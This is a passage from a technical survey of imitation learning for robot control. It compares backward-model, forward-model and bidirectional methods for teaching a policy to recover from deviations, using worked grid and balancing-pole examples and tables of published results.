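A gripper that has strayed to a2 can move right, then down, to reach b3, where the expert's next two moves take it to the cup. The path from c4 also works, but it takes four moves to reach the cup, while going up through b4 would take only two. A backward path leads to the demonstration, but the route may be poor. The model could even step back from b3 to b4, because moving left from b4 leads to b3. It would then label b4 with a left move, which contradicts the expert's own move there.

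### Learning predecessors from practice

Schroecker, Vecerik and Scholz (2019), in *Generative Predecessor Models for Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning*, train a backward model on the learner's own practice. Their method, GPRIL, is a form of distribution matching. For a demonstrated state $\bar s$ and action $\bar a$, it tries to increase

$$\log \pi(\bar a \mid \bar s) + \log d^{\pi}(\bar s),$$

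where $d^\pi(\bar s)$ is how often the learner visits $\bar s$. The first term is ordinary cloning. The second is harder to increase because it depends on everything the learner does before it arrives.

The learner can reach $\bar s$ only from some previous state, so

$$d^\pi(\bar s) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)\,T(\bar s \mid s,a).$$

Differentiating the logarithm gives, for each predecessor, one term for the action there and another for how often the learner reaches that predecessor. The second term expands in the same way, one step further back. Actions taken long before the arrival have little effect on it, so Schroecker and colleagues give them less weight. The gradient is then approximately proportional to

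$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim B(\cdot \mid \bar s)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\big],$$

$$B(s,a \mid \bar s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\gamma^j\,P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a \mid s_{t+j+1} = \bar s).$$

The learner should raise the probability of the actions that led it to demonstrated states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value used in the simulated tests, these actions come an average of 10 steps before it reaches those states.

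Suppose the learner turns left or right at a fork with equal probability, and reaches a demonstrated state after 80% of left turns and 20% of right turns. Then 80% of its arrivals follow a left turn, and a policy trained on those arrivals turns left 80% of the time. In the next round of practice, 94% of arrivals follow a left turn, and the share keeps rising towards 100% with each further round.

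As explained earlier, a backward model depends on the habits of whoever collected the data. GPRIL needs this dependence, because its gradient refers to arrivals under the learner's current policy. For the same reason, the learner has to keep practising. The method repeats three steps:

1. Practise with the current policy and store the runs.
2. Pick a stored state and action together with a later state from the same run. Train one network to predict the earlier state from the later one, and another to predict the action from both.
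3. Generate a predecessor for each of a batch of demonstrated states, and train the policy on equal numbers of demonstrated and generated pairs.

The networks jump across the whole gap at once, which avoids the errors that build up in a long chain of single steps.

Schroecker and colleagues had a simulated arm push an elastic clip into a socket whose angle varied from trial to trial. GPRIL succeeded most often, followed by GAIL and then cloning, and it needed several orders of magnitude less practice than GAIL. In a second task, inserting a peg, they reduced 25 demonstrations to every tenth state, and then to the final state of each. GPRIL's success rate stayed about the same. With final states alone, GPRIL also learned to insert the peg faster, since it didn't have to follow the expert's route, while GAIL became unstable. Final states can therefore be enough when the learner can also practice,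 although 25 of them show much more about the range of socket angles than one would.

GPRIL also learned to insert the peg with a physical robot arm, both in a fixed socket and in one whose angle varied by up to about 6 degrees. It learned from 20 demonstrations recorded by moving the arm by hand, which gives states but no actions. GPRIL can use such recordings by dropping the cloning term. Collecting and training on 2,000 attempts took 18.5 hours for the fixed socket and 16.5 for the variable one, although the policies were already good well before the end. Because the outcome varied a lot between training runs, these results come from the best run in each condition, so they show that the method can work on a real arm but not how reliably.

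### Working from the demonstrations alone

Park and Wong (2022), in *Robust Imitation of a Few Demonstrations with a Backwards Model*, do without practice. Their method, BMIL, learns both parts of its backward model from the demonstrations:

$$p(s,a \mid s') = p(a \mid s')\;p(s \mid a,s').$$

As in Deep RLSP, described earlier, one network predicts the last action and another predicts the previous state. Each outputs a Gaussian distribution, and training maximises the probability the networks assign to the recorded transitions.

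Left to itself, such a model would mostly retrace the demonstration. The program therefore widens the bell curve for the first action that it samples, so that the path branches off, and uses the ordinary curve for the rest. Because the model is unreliable far from its data, the paths are short. They have one step in a pushing task, up to three in a pick-and-place task and up to ten in the others. The policy then learns from demonstrated and generated pairs by cloning, with the loss

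$$p_d\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{demo}}[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)] + (1-p_d)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{paths}}[-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)].$$

The share of demonstrated pairs, $p_d$, was between 0.5 and 0.95. A high share prevents contradictory labels, such as the move left from b4, from outweighing the expert's labels.

Park and Wong tested BMIL on nine simulated tasks, using demonstrations that began at a single start or close to it. They compared it with cloning and with VINS, which learns a value function that favours returning to demonstrated states. The new starts varied the gripper's position over the whole table, the agent's place in a maze, or the joints of a robot hand. The table shows the percentage of successful trials.

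| Task (demonstrations) | Cloning, new starts | VINS, new starts | BMIL, new starts | Cloning, original start | BMIL, original start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push an object (5) | 12.1 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 99.8 | 99.5 |
| Pick and place (10) | 4.1 | 3.4 | 17.5 | 100 | 99.2 |
| Point in U-shaped maze (20) | 49.0 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Point in maze of rooms (20) | 36.8 | 17.3 | 38.6 | 96.0 | 95.7 |
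| Point in maze of corridors (20) | 33.7 | 37.7 | 38.9 | 87.2 | 90.6 |
| Ant in U-shaped maze (20) | 63.0 | 44.7 | 64.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Ant in maze of rooms (20) | 33.2 | 30.2 | 29.1 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Ant in maze of corridors (20) | 21.7 | 19.6 | 17.6 | 95.9 | 90.1 |
| Hand moves a ball (20) | 7.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 100 | 100 |

BMIL clearly beat cloning from new starts on four tasks: pushing, pick and place, the point in the corridors and the hand. It clearly did worse on two of the Ant mazes, and the other three differences are within the reported uncertainty. With the point in the U-shaped maze, BMIL's success rate from the original start was also 24 percentage points lower than cloning's, with no gain from new starts. On pick and place, BMIL succeeded four times as often as cloning but failed in more than 80% of trials. Its successes were concentrated near the demonstrated path, as expected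 from paths of at most three steps.

Longer training doesn't explain the gains, since giving cloning up to 20 times as many updates did not improve it on the two gripper tasks. Park and Wong also replaced the backward model with a forward one, which succeeded in 12.4% of pushing trials and 4.1% of pick-and-place trials, about the same as cloning. But the forward version took its actions from the learner's own policy and used them as labels, so it mostly taught the policy to repeat itself. This makes it a weak test of forward models in general, which can also be used to search for an action that leads back to the demonstration.

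All of these tests used more than one demonstration. On pick and place, cloning succeeded every time from the original start with three demonstrations. BMIL needed at least five to do as well, because its backward model needs more data to train stably.

### Moving outward with supplementary data

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning with Model-based Reverse Augmentation*, add supplementary data, which can show transitions that the expert never made. Their method, SRA, trains the backward model on both sets of data and then repeats four steps:

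1. Choose the target states. These include every demonstrated state and any other state where the policy is at least as confident as it is, on average, in the demonstrated ones.
2. Generate paths of five steps backwards from the targets.
3. Sample states from these paths, with a preference for those where the policy is less confident.
4. Train the policy by reinforcement learning on the expert, supplementary and sampled data. Expert steps have a reward of 1 and all others a reward of 0.

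Confidence is the probability density that the policy gives to its average action. For a single command, this is about 4 at a standard deviation of 0.1 and about 1 at 0.4. SRA samples states in inverse proportion to confidence, so it would draw the less certain state four times as often.

In the grid, only the middle row would be a target at first. Once the policy is confident in rows a and c, paths can start from there and reach squares more than five steps out. However, the policy can be wrongly confident in a state from which it never reaches the demonstration. Paths towards such a state add little, and reinforcement learning gives them little value.

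Reinforcement learning also avoids detours, which cloning would copy. Suppose the expert stays at the cup after arriving and keeps earning 1 per step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, every demonstrated state is then worth 10. At c4, moving up to b4 is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, while the path through c3 is worth $0.81 \times 10 = 8.1$, so the learner takes the shorter path.

The same rewards can fail if the task ends on arrival. From b4, the expert's last move then earns a total of 1. But a learner that keeps moving left to b3 and back earns 1 on every second step, for a discounted total of $0.9/(1-0.81) \approx 4.7$, so it would do better by never reaching the cup. The classifier rewards described earlier have the same weakness. The tests by Shao and colleagues don't show this, because in their mazes the agent has to stay at the goal and their other robots have to keep moving.

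They used five expert runs per task. The supplementary data came from an agent heading for random goals in the mazes, and from a half-trained policy for the moving robots in the table. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100. The column without generated paths shows results with the same learner and rewards, and the next column shows results with generated paths but without the gradual expansion.

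| Task | Cloning | No generated paths | Paths, no expansion | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 100 | 65 | 143 | 155 |
| Medium maze | 45 | 83 | 110 | 147 |
| Large maze | 16 | 108 | 92 | 150 |
| Hopper | 73 | 60 | 69 | 90 |
| Cheetah | 13 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Walker | 99 | 98 | 97 | 101 |
| Ant | 51 | 87 | 88 | 89 |

Generated paths helped considerably in the mazes, where an agent can easily end up far from the demonstrated route. But in the large maze they helped only when the targets moved outward, presumably because paths that go only five steps back from the expert's route cover little of the maze. Among the moving robots, only Hopper improved clearly. SRA had the highest score of nine methods in all six maze settings and in four of the eight other settings. The forward-model method MILO scored between 48 and 75 in the three mazes in the table.

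Shao and colleagues also combined the generated paths with four reinforcement learning algorithms on these seven tasks. Scores rose in 24 of 28 comparisons, but with one algorithm, TD3BC, Cheetah's score fell from 43 to 1 and Ant's from 90 to 42. Whether the paths help therefore depends on how the learner uses them. Shao and colleagues describe SRA as the first use of reverse augmentation in offline imitation (imitation without further practice), but BMIL had done this two years earlier. BMIL is not among their baselines, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the supplementary data.

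### When no way leads back

Park and Wong assume that from any state near the demonstration, some action leads towards it. This assumption fails if the arm knocks the cup off the table and cannot reach the floor.

An accurate backward model never generates a path that starts with the cup on the floor, so the learner has no label for that state and, more importantly, nothing that teaches it not to drop the cup. A generated path might carry the cup along the edge of the table, because every step succeeds in the model. On a real arm, a small error along that path could knock the cup off, but the policy learns from it as readily as from a path across the middle of the table.

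Park and Wong exclude irrecoverable states from their setting. For future work, they suggest resampling paths that contain unsafe states or building a measure of safety into the backward model. Both approaches would require knowing which states are unsafe, but a successful demonstration contains no examples of them.

A path back to the demonstration can include irreversible steps, because the learner only has to get from its present state to a demonstrated one. For example, dropping an empty wrapper into a bin is hard to undo, but a path that includes this step is valid if it ends on the demonstration.

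Playing a recording backwards has the stricter requirement that some action must be able to produce each reversed step. *RESTA* (2026) uses pairs of opposite tasks and turns demonstrations of one into demonstrations of the other by reversing the order of the observations and labeling each with the robot's next position in the reversed sequence. For example, a recording of an arm taking a cup off a shelf could become a recording of it putting the cup back. But a reversed recording of a falling cup shows the cup rising into the gripper, which no command to the robot can cause. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) filters out such transitions. It uses an inverse dynamics model to predict an action for each reversed step, then a forward model to check whether that action would produce the step.

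### Predecessors that could not occur

A backward network always outputs a preceding state, even when none exists. Suppose a wall fills square a3 in the grid. No square then leads to b3 by a move down, but a network that has seen downward moves elsewhere will probably predict a3. The resulting label, to move down from a3, does little harm because the gripper can never be inside the wall. But if the path continues back from a3 to a2, it teaches a gripper in a2 to move right, into the wall. This could happen in SRA's maze tests, where the method picks backward actions uniformly at random to cover more of the maze.

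BMIL's bell curves, like BCO's, average different actions. If the recorded agent reached a corner by moving right half the time and up the other half, the model may predict a diagonal move from a previous state inside the wall. Park and Wong suggest better representations and more powerful networks might improve the maze results. For its moving robots, SRA uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that can generate several distinct actions instead of their average.

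BMIL also has to learn about states beside the path from data that contain only the path. For the balancing pole from earlier, the next tilt is 1.2 times the present tilt plus the command. In the recording, a command of −7 takes the tilt from 10 degrees to 5, and a command of −3.5 takes it from 5 to 2.5. A backward model has to predict the previous tilt from the later tilt $s'$ and the command $u$. The table compares three rules that fit both steps perfectly. At the tilt of 5, the program branches off the path by changing the preceding command from −7 to −5.

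| Rule for the previous tilt | Predicted with the recorded −7 | Predicted with −5 | Real tilt after sending −5 there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(s'-u)/1.2$ (true) | 10 | 8.3 | 5 |
| $2s'$ | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| $-5s'-5u$ | 10 | 0 | −5 |

The rules agree only when the program leaves the expert's command unchanged. The second rule produces a weaker correction than the expert's, but it still brings the pole closer to upright. The third teaches the learner to tip over an upright pole. Nothing in the recording shows which rule is right, so when the program widens the action, there is no evidence to support the model's predictions.

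Several slightly different demonstrations reduce this ambiguity, which may be another reason BMIL needs at least five. Park and Wong also argue that the paths only need to point in roughly the right direction. That would be true of the second rule but not of the third.

A backward model trained only on the demonstration can't supply the parts of the task that the log leaves out. If the cup log begins with the cup already in the gripper, a path back to an empty gripper would have to include a grasp, and the training data contain none. Supplementary data that include grasps could fill this gap. If the log stops 10 centimetres short of the shelf, even perfect backward paths bring the cup only to that point.

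### Replaying the paths forward

A program can test each generated path in a simulator by starting from the path's earliest state, running the actions in forward order and measuring how far the final state is from the demonstrated state. It can then discard paths that miss by more than some tolerance. Deep RLSP similarly uses a simulator to correct its stored transitions. All nine of BMIL's test tasks ran in a simulator, but Park and Wong did not report such a check, so it is unclear how many of their paths led back to the demonstration.

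How far from the demonstration a path back may end should depend on the policy. If a cloned policy succeeds from anywhere within 2 centimetres of the demonstrated path, a path back that ends 1 centimetre away is close enough. A safer test is to run the policy from the end of the replayed path and see whether it completes the task, since a path can end close to the demonstration in position but with the wrong speed or a loose grip.

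A learned forward model is a weaker substitute, especially if it is learned from the same recording. For the pole, the wrong pair from earlier, $a = -0.2$ and $b = -1$, also fits the recording. A model with these values predicts that sending −5 to an upright pole produces a tilt of 5, so the third rule in the table passes the check, although the real tilt would be −5. The check is more informative if the model was also trained on other actions near the demonstration.

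Without a simulator, the program can at least limit how far it trusts the labels. Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *CCIL*, criticise BMIL for its lack of theory and derive a bound on the error of each label. They learn a forward model from the demonstrations and penalise it for changing too abruptly. Then they solve for an earlier state from which the expert's action, or a slightly altered one, would lead to a demonstrated state. For a label that reuses the expert's action, the model's prediction is wrong by at most

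$$\epsilon + (K_1 + K_2)\,\lVert s^G - s^* \rVert,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's error at the demonstrated state $s^*$, $s^G$ is the generated state, and $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how steeply the real and learned dynamics change. The bound grows with distance, so the program discards labels that are too far away.

On a simulated pendulum, the average error was 0.024, within the bound of about 0.065. Ke and colleagues report that the method did best on 10 of 14 simulated tasks and about as well as cloning on the rest. But the bound assumes that the real dynamics change smoothly near the label, and it relies on a limit for those dynamics that may be impossible to determine from the recording. When the pendulum bounced off fixed angles, the advantage over cloning shrank. Grasping a cup involves the same kind of abrupt change, since a gripper that closes a millimetre too early may miss the cup.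 *Data Efficient Behavior Cloning for Fine Manipulation via Continuity-based Corrective Labels* (2024) applies the method to precise handling tasks and includes a setting for how large a neighbourhood to trust.

### Later ways to teach recovery

Several later methods teach recovery without a backward model. *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning* (Shen, Peng and Huang, 2025) trains one network to predict the next state and another to correct that prediction and choose an action, so that small deviations shrink over time. *RaC* (2025) has people demonstrate recoveries and corrections alongside complete runs, which isn't possible if the recording already exists. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) studies how a learner should explore states it can recover from, and none of its five baselines uses a backward model.

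Other methods generate recoveries by running them. *IntervenGen* (2024) adapts a person's recorded recovery to a new mistake, executes it, and filters the results because some adapted recoveries fail. *Simulation-Driven Railway Delay Prediction* (2025) lets a learned policy drift in a simulator and generates corrective labels there, but gives the labels less weight the further the simulated trains are from the recorded ones.

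*PGDG* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a single demonstration of a two-armed robot handling an object. It first moves the demonstrated motion to new object positions, then varies the commands at random, simulates each attempt from start to finish and keeps only the successes. Among these, it favours runs that stray a moderate distance from the demonstration and recover, and it removes near-duplicates. Finally, it improves the actions in the states furthest from the demonstration and checks that the task still succeeds.

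They compared the resulting policies with ones trained only on the motion moved to new positions. When the task was to flip a cardboard box quickly, success rose from 38% to 93% in simulation and from 35% to 82% on the real robot, with 40 trials per condition. The other three tasks also improved. These results are stronger evidence than any of the backward-model tests that recovery can be learned from one run, but the method required a simulator and an automatic test of success. Dai and colleagues also note that it explores only near the demonstration, so it won't find an entirely different way to do the task.

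On the real robot, most failures happened because the box slipped. The simulator treated the box as rigid, but real cardboard gives way at the surface and edges, which reduced the grip. A recovery that succeeds in simulation, or a backward path that passes a replay check, can therefore still fail on the robot.

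## Using forward models, alone and together with backward ones

A forward model can predict where the learner's own mistakes would lead, whereas a backward model only generates paths into the demonstration. The program starts from some state, takes the policy's action, predicts the next state and repeats. It can then compare the simulated run with the recording and adjust the policy to bring the two closer, without moving the robot. Unlike the forward version of BMIL, which uses the learner's actions as labels, this approach evaluates them by where they lead. In the earlier cup example, it favours halving the remaining distance over following a script, provided the expert would have wanted to rejoin the demonstrated path.

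### Training on several steps at once

Balim and colleagues build such simulations into the training objective. From each recorded state $y_t$, the program simulates $h$ steps of the policy with the known dynamics. It then compares the simulated states $\hat x$ with the recorded ones, and the policy's commands with the recorded commands $v$. Apart from weights on the two terms, the policy minimises

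$$\sum_t \sum_{\tau=1}^{h} \Big( \lVert y_{t+\tau} - \hat x_{t+\tau} \rVert^2 + \lVert v_{t+\tau-1} - \pi_\theta(\hat x_{t+\tau-1}) \rVert^2 \Big), \qquad \hat x_t = y_t .$$

Comparing states helps when the recorded commands are noisy. Suppose the balancing pole's tilt falls from 10 degrees to 5 and then to 2.5, but the log records the first command as −7.5 instead of −7. Cloning the two commands gives the rule $u = -0.74x$. A command of −7.5 would have brought the pole to 4.5 degrees, not the recorded 5. Fitting the tilts alone gives the correct rule, $u = -0.7x$. Weighting both terms equally, with $h = 1$, gives $u = -0.72x$.

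Long simulations are slow to optimise because the program has to trace the effect of each parameter through every step. Balim and colleagues therefore train a separate predictor for each number of steps ahead, which maps $y_t$ directly to $\hat x_{t+\tau}$. They also penalise successive predictions that disagree with the known dynamics. They call this predictive imitation learning (PIL) and report that it beat cloning in simulation, with and without noise. For linear systems and one-step predictions, they prove that the expected noise term in the error bound is smaller for PIL than for cloning if the states are measured accurately enough relative to the commands. This result compares upper bounds rather than actual errors, and it assumes that the predictor matches the expert's true behaviour.

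These simulations don't necessarily teach a policy to recover from deviations. If a policy reproduces a noise-free recording exactly, a simulation that starts on the recorded path never leaves it, and the loss is zero for every $h$. The clone in the earlier example with two possible systems has zero loss for this reason, even though a small push makes it diverge. The program has to start some simulations beside the path or add randomness to the policy's actions to expose this fault.

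### A penalty for uncertainty

When the dynamics are unknown, a learned model can make a bad policy look good. Chang, Uehara and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*, address this with a penalty for actions whose effects the model doesn't know. Their method, MILO, uses a few state-action pairs from an expert and a large supplementary set of transitions from a less skilled policy. It has three steps:

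1. Train several forward models $g_1, g_2, \dots$ on the supplementary data, each from a different random start.
2. Define the penalty $b(s,a)$ as the largest disagreement between any two models about the next state.
3. Train a policy inside the learned model to visit the same states and actions as the expert while avoiding the penalty.

In symbols, the policy solves

$$\min_\pi \max_f \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_{\text{simulated}}\big[f(s,a) + b(s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[f(s,a)\big] \Big\}.$$

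The function $f$ plays the role of the classifier in other distribution-matching methods, but here it is high for behavior that the learner shows and the expert doesn't. The practical version also includes a cloning term.

The table shows how the penalty works with the pole at 10 degrees, using the three pairs of values that fitted the pole recording earlier.

| Command | $a=1.2$, $b=1$ | $a=-0.2$, $b=-1$ | $a=0.675$, $b=0.25$ | Largest disagreement |
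|---|---|---|---|---|
| −7, the expert's | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| None | 12 | −2 | 6.75 | 14 |
| −12 | 0 | 10 | 3.75 | 10 |

The expert's command carries no penalty because the models all predict the same result for it. The penalty also favours adjusting the command to the pole's angle over repeating a fixed sequence of commands. If the pole starts at 11 degrees and the learner still sends −7, the predictions differ by up to 1.4 degrees, but if it follows the expert's rule, they all match. This depends on the models being linear. Neural networks trained on the same few points could give different predictions at 11 degrees whatever the command.

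Chang and colleagues prove a bound for tasks where each of $H$ steps costs between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

$$8H^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\min(\sigma(s,a),1)\big] + 2H\sqrt{\frac{\log(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\sigma$ limits the model's error, $n$ is the number of expert pairs and $|\mathcal F|$ the number of candidate functions $f$. The first term averages the model's error only over what the expert does, so the supplementary data have to cover the expert's behaviour but not the whole task. Even so, the model must be very accurate. With 100 steps and an average $\sigma$ of 0.001, this term is 80 out of a possible 100. For $n = 100$, a thousand candidate functions and $\delta = 0.05$, the second term adds 46. It also assumes independent expert pairs, which successive steps of a single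 run are not.

In the tests, the supplementary data contained a million steps from policies that earned 25% to 66% of the expert's return. MILO beat cloning and ValueDICE, a distribution-matching method, on all five simulated robots. The next table shows MILO's return as a percentage of the expert's, including results with poorer supplementary data.

| Robot | Original data | From a policy about half as good | From random actions |
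|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 95 | 66 | 42 |
| Walker | 72 | 27 | 23 |
| Cheetah | 96 | 1 | 1 |
| Ant | 102 | 99 | 21 |
| Humanoid | 88 | 72 | 8 |

Chang and colleagues drew a small random sample of expert pairs from a pool of 100 runs, because cloning already works well on these robots with one complete run. The results therefore show that MILO can learn from a few scattered examples, which is a different problem from learning from one continuous recording. When they supplied as many pairs as one run contains, MILO also matched the expert on Walker and Humanoid.

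### What the penalty rules out

The penalty discourages unfamiliar actions whether or not they are harmful. Suppose the cup falls on its side, and the only way to stand it up is to turn the wrist in a way that appears in neither the expert's data nor the supplementary data. The models' predictions of the result differ, so the learner avoids that turn. In the theoretical version, the penalty is $H$ times the model's uncertainty, where $H$ is the number of steps. Over 100 steps, an uncertainty of 0.01 is penalized as heavily as the worst possible single step.

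The results with poorer data fit this objection but don't prove it, because poorer data also make the models less accurate. On Hopper and Walker, removing the penalty generally made MILO worse and less stable. MILO also scored far below SRA in the mazes described earlier, where the learner had to cross areas away from the expert's route. That comparison is between two complete methods, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty either. The objection matters most when there is only a single run and no supplementary data, because the models then have little evidence about anything outside that run.

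### Imitating backward paths and practising forward

A learner can simulate backward to find ways to reach a good state and forward to find out what to do from there. In *Backward Imitation and Forward Reinforcement Learning via Bi-directional Model Rollouts*, Pan and Lin (2022) simulate in both directions to train a policy, whereas Deep RLSP, described earlier, does so to infer a reward. Their method, BIFRL, uses a known reward and no expert. The learner trains both models on data from its own practice and picks the states it currently values most. A generative network adds more states that the learner would value highly.

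From these states, the program simulates backwards and clones the resulting paths in forward order, as if an expert had demonstrated them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{backward}} = -\sum_i \log \pi(a_i \mid s_i).$$

It also simulates forwards and improves the policy on those steps by reinforcement learning, with the loss

$$\mathcal L_{\text{forward}} = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, e^{Q-V}\big)\big].$$

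This makes an action more probable the more its expected return $Q$ exceeds the state's value $V$. For example, if the learner has once held the cup just above the shelf, it can use the backward paths to learn how to get there again and the forward ones to try different ways of putting the cup down.

Backward paths can mislead the policy in two ways. The model may predict the wrong previous state, and the actions it proposes may differ from those the policy would take. For backward paths of $k$ steps, Pan and Lin bound the resulting difference in return by

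$$\frac{2r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{k+1})}{1-\gamma}\,\big(\epsilon_\pi + k(\epsilon_\pi + \epsilon_m)\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\epsilon_m$ the model's error and $\epsilon_\pi$ the difference between the policies. With $r_{\max} = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $\epsilon_\pi = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_m = 0.001$, the bound is 2.5 for ten steps and 0.76 for five. Forward simulations use the policy's own actions, so they avoid the second problem, and Pan and Lin conclude that backward paths should be shorter than forward ones. On Hopper, two-thirds of the forward length gave the best results.

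BIFRL learned faster than earlier model-based methods on four of six simulated tasks. It made little difference on a version of Hopper without early endings, and a planning method did better on the pendulum. In a separate comparison on Hopper, cloning the backward paths led to faster learning than adding them to the reinforcement-learning data, which is what an earlier method did.

Backward and forward models could be combined in the same way when a log stops early. Backward paths from demonstrated states would teach the learner to reach the recorded part, and forward simulations from the last frame would search for the missing ending. The search would need a reward, because the log doesn't show a successful ending. Pan and Lin did not test this use.

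### Rejecting impossible reversals

The filter for reversed transitions in *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mentioned earlier, lets a robot share data between opposite tasks, such as opening and closing a door. For a recorded step from $s$ to $s'$, the inverse dynamics model $h$ gives the return action $\bar a$ and the forward model $g$ gives its predicted result $\hat s$:

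$$\bar a = h(s', s), \qquad \hat s = g(s', \bar a).$$

The program keeps the reversed step only if $\lVert s - \hat s \rVert$ is below a threshold $\beta$.

Suppose one robot opens a door by its handle, and another closes a door by pushing it with an open hand. The state gives the angles of the hand and the door around the hinge, and whether the gripper holds the handle. With $\beta$ at 1 degree, the check could go as follows.

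| | Opening by the handle | Closing by pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded step | Hand and door go from 20° to 25° | Hand and door go from 25° to 20° |
| Required in reverse | Hand and door go from 25° to 20° | Hand and door go from 20° to 25° |
| Proposed action | Move the hand back 5° | Move the hand back 5° |
| Predicted result | Hand at 20.1°, door at 20.2° | Hand at 25°, door at 20° |
| Error | 0.2° | 5° |
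| Decision | Accept | Reject |

In the rejected case, the open hand moves away and the door stays where it is. If the state didn't include the grip, the forward model couldn't distinguish the two situations and might accept both steps. The filter can also reject a valid step if the inverse dynamics model proposes a poor action for it.

A rejected recording still contains useful information about the door. The method gives each door angle in a successful closing run a potential that falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. If the door passed through 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 degrees at equal intervals, the potentials are 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Without discounting, a learner practising the opening task then receives an extra reward of 0.25 for every 10 degrees it opens the door. Like all potential shaping, this leaves the best policy unchanged, so the learner can still discover that it has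 to grasp the handle.

The method learned faster and reached better final performance than its baselines on two sets of simulated robot tasks. In those tests, the robot practised both a task and its opposite, with a reward for each, and trained both models on the resulting data. A learner with one recording of the opposite task could use the same potentials but would have much less data for checking the reversed steps.

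### A model that runs both ways

Some forward models can run backwards without any separate training. Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *LeHami*, learn one from video. An encoder turns each frame into a list of numbers $q$, which act like positions, and the program calculates their rates of change $p$. The model then learns two energy functions, $T(p)$ and $V(q,u)$, where $u$ is the action. Apart from a scaling factor, each step of length $\Delta$ consists of three updates:

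$$p_{1/2} = p - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla V(q,u), \qquad q' = q + \Delta\,\nabla T(p_{1/2}), \qquad p' = p_{1/2} - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\nabla V(q',u).$$

Each update changes one quantity by an amount that depends only on the other quantity and the action, so the program can undo it exactly. For a simple spring, $V = q^2/2$ and $T = p^2/2$. If $q = 1$, $p = 0$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the updates give $p_{1/2} = -0.25$, $q' = 0.875$ and $p' = -0.469$. Running the same updates from there with $\Delta = -0.5$ restores $q = 1$ and $p = 0$.

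The round trip works even if the model has learned the wrong energies, so its success isn't evidence of accuracy. Yalovetzky and colleagues therefore started from the middle of unseen recordings, ran the model backwards with the recorded actions and compared the result with the earlier frames. The table gives the average error in a pendulum's angle, in degrees. The guess comes from the better of two simple rules, repeating the starting angle or predicting the average.

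| Steps | Free pendulum, forward | Free pendulum, backward | Guess | Driven pendulum, forward | Driven pendulum, backward | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 69 | 20 | 19 | 60 |
| 10 | 26 | 26 | 74 | 30 | 29 | 59 |
| 20 | 30 | 29 | 60 | 41 | 39 | 58 |

The model recovers the past about as well as it predicts the future, although errors of 30 degrees would be too large for most robot tasks. After 20 steps, the backward predictions of the driven pendulum's speed were no better than a guess.

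Such a model would have an important advantage over an ordinary backward model for finding ways into a demonstration, because it inverts the forward dynamics directly, without mixing in which actions the data collector tended to take. The program would still have to choose the earlier actions, but it could try several and obtain a previous state for each.

LeHami can't represent much of what happens when a robot handles objects. If a cup slides across a table and friction stops it, pushes of different strengths from different places can leave it at rest in the same spot. LeHami rules this out because its steps never turn two different states into the same one. Yalovetzky and colleagues name strong friction as a limitation and leave contact and real video for future work. LeHami also planned less successfully than a conventional world model. None of the tests involved imitating an expert,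 so they provide no direct evidence about learning from one run.

### Returning to an earlier decision

A robot usually can't return to the exact moment before a mistake, but a program can save the state of a simulation and restart from it. *Rollback* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a world model that predicts camera images and the robot's joint positions. The program returns to a decision point in a recorded attempt and simulates forwards from there with other actions. It doesn't need a backward model because it has stored the earlier situation.

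A tree search gives more simulations to branches that look promising, and a trained model classifies each simulated attempt as a success or failure. The value of an action is the share of its continuations that succeed. If one way of releasing a ball succeeds in three of four continuations and another, from the same moment, succeeds in one of four, their values are 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing both by the higher value gives 1 and 0.33, which the program converts to grades of 5 and 2 on a five-point scale. The program trains the policy to produce actions of a given grade, and sets the grade to 5 when the robot acts. Meanwhile, the robot keeps practising, and the program uses the new recordings to correct the world model.

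The table shows success rates on a real robot. The comparison method, RISE, used the same world model but simulated only forwards and relied on a learned value function.

| Task | Trials | Cloning | RISE | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove blocks from a tower | 150 | 48.7% | 58.7% | 69.3% |
| Toss a ball into a bucket | 90 | 23.3% | 28.9% | 40.0% |
| Tabletop curling | 135 | 48.9% | 52.6% | 64.4% |

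Each advantage over RISE is only one and a half to two standard errors, but all three are in the same direction. Correcting the world model was important, since success at tossing the ball was 26.7% without the corrections. On curling recordings, the corrections reduced the average error per pixel from 19.5 to 13.0, although the corrected model had been trained on those same recordings.

Luo and colleagues started with a pretrained robot policy and a set of teleoperated demonstrations for each task, then trained for eight hours on 48 graphics processors. *Rollback* is therefore evidence about improving a partly working policy, not about imitation from one run. A single recording could supply decision points for the same search, but the learner would also need a world model and a way to judge success.

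### Forward-backward representations

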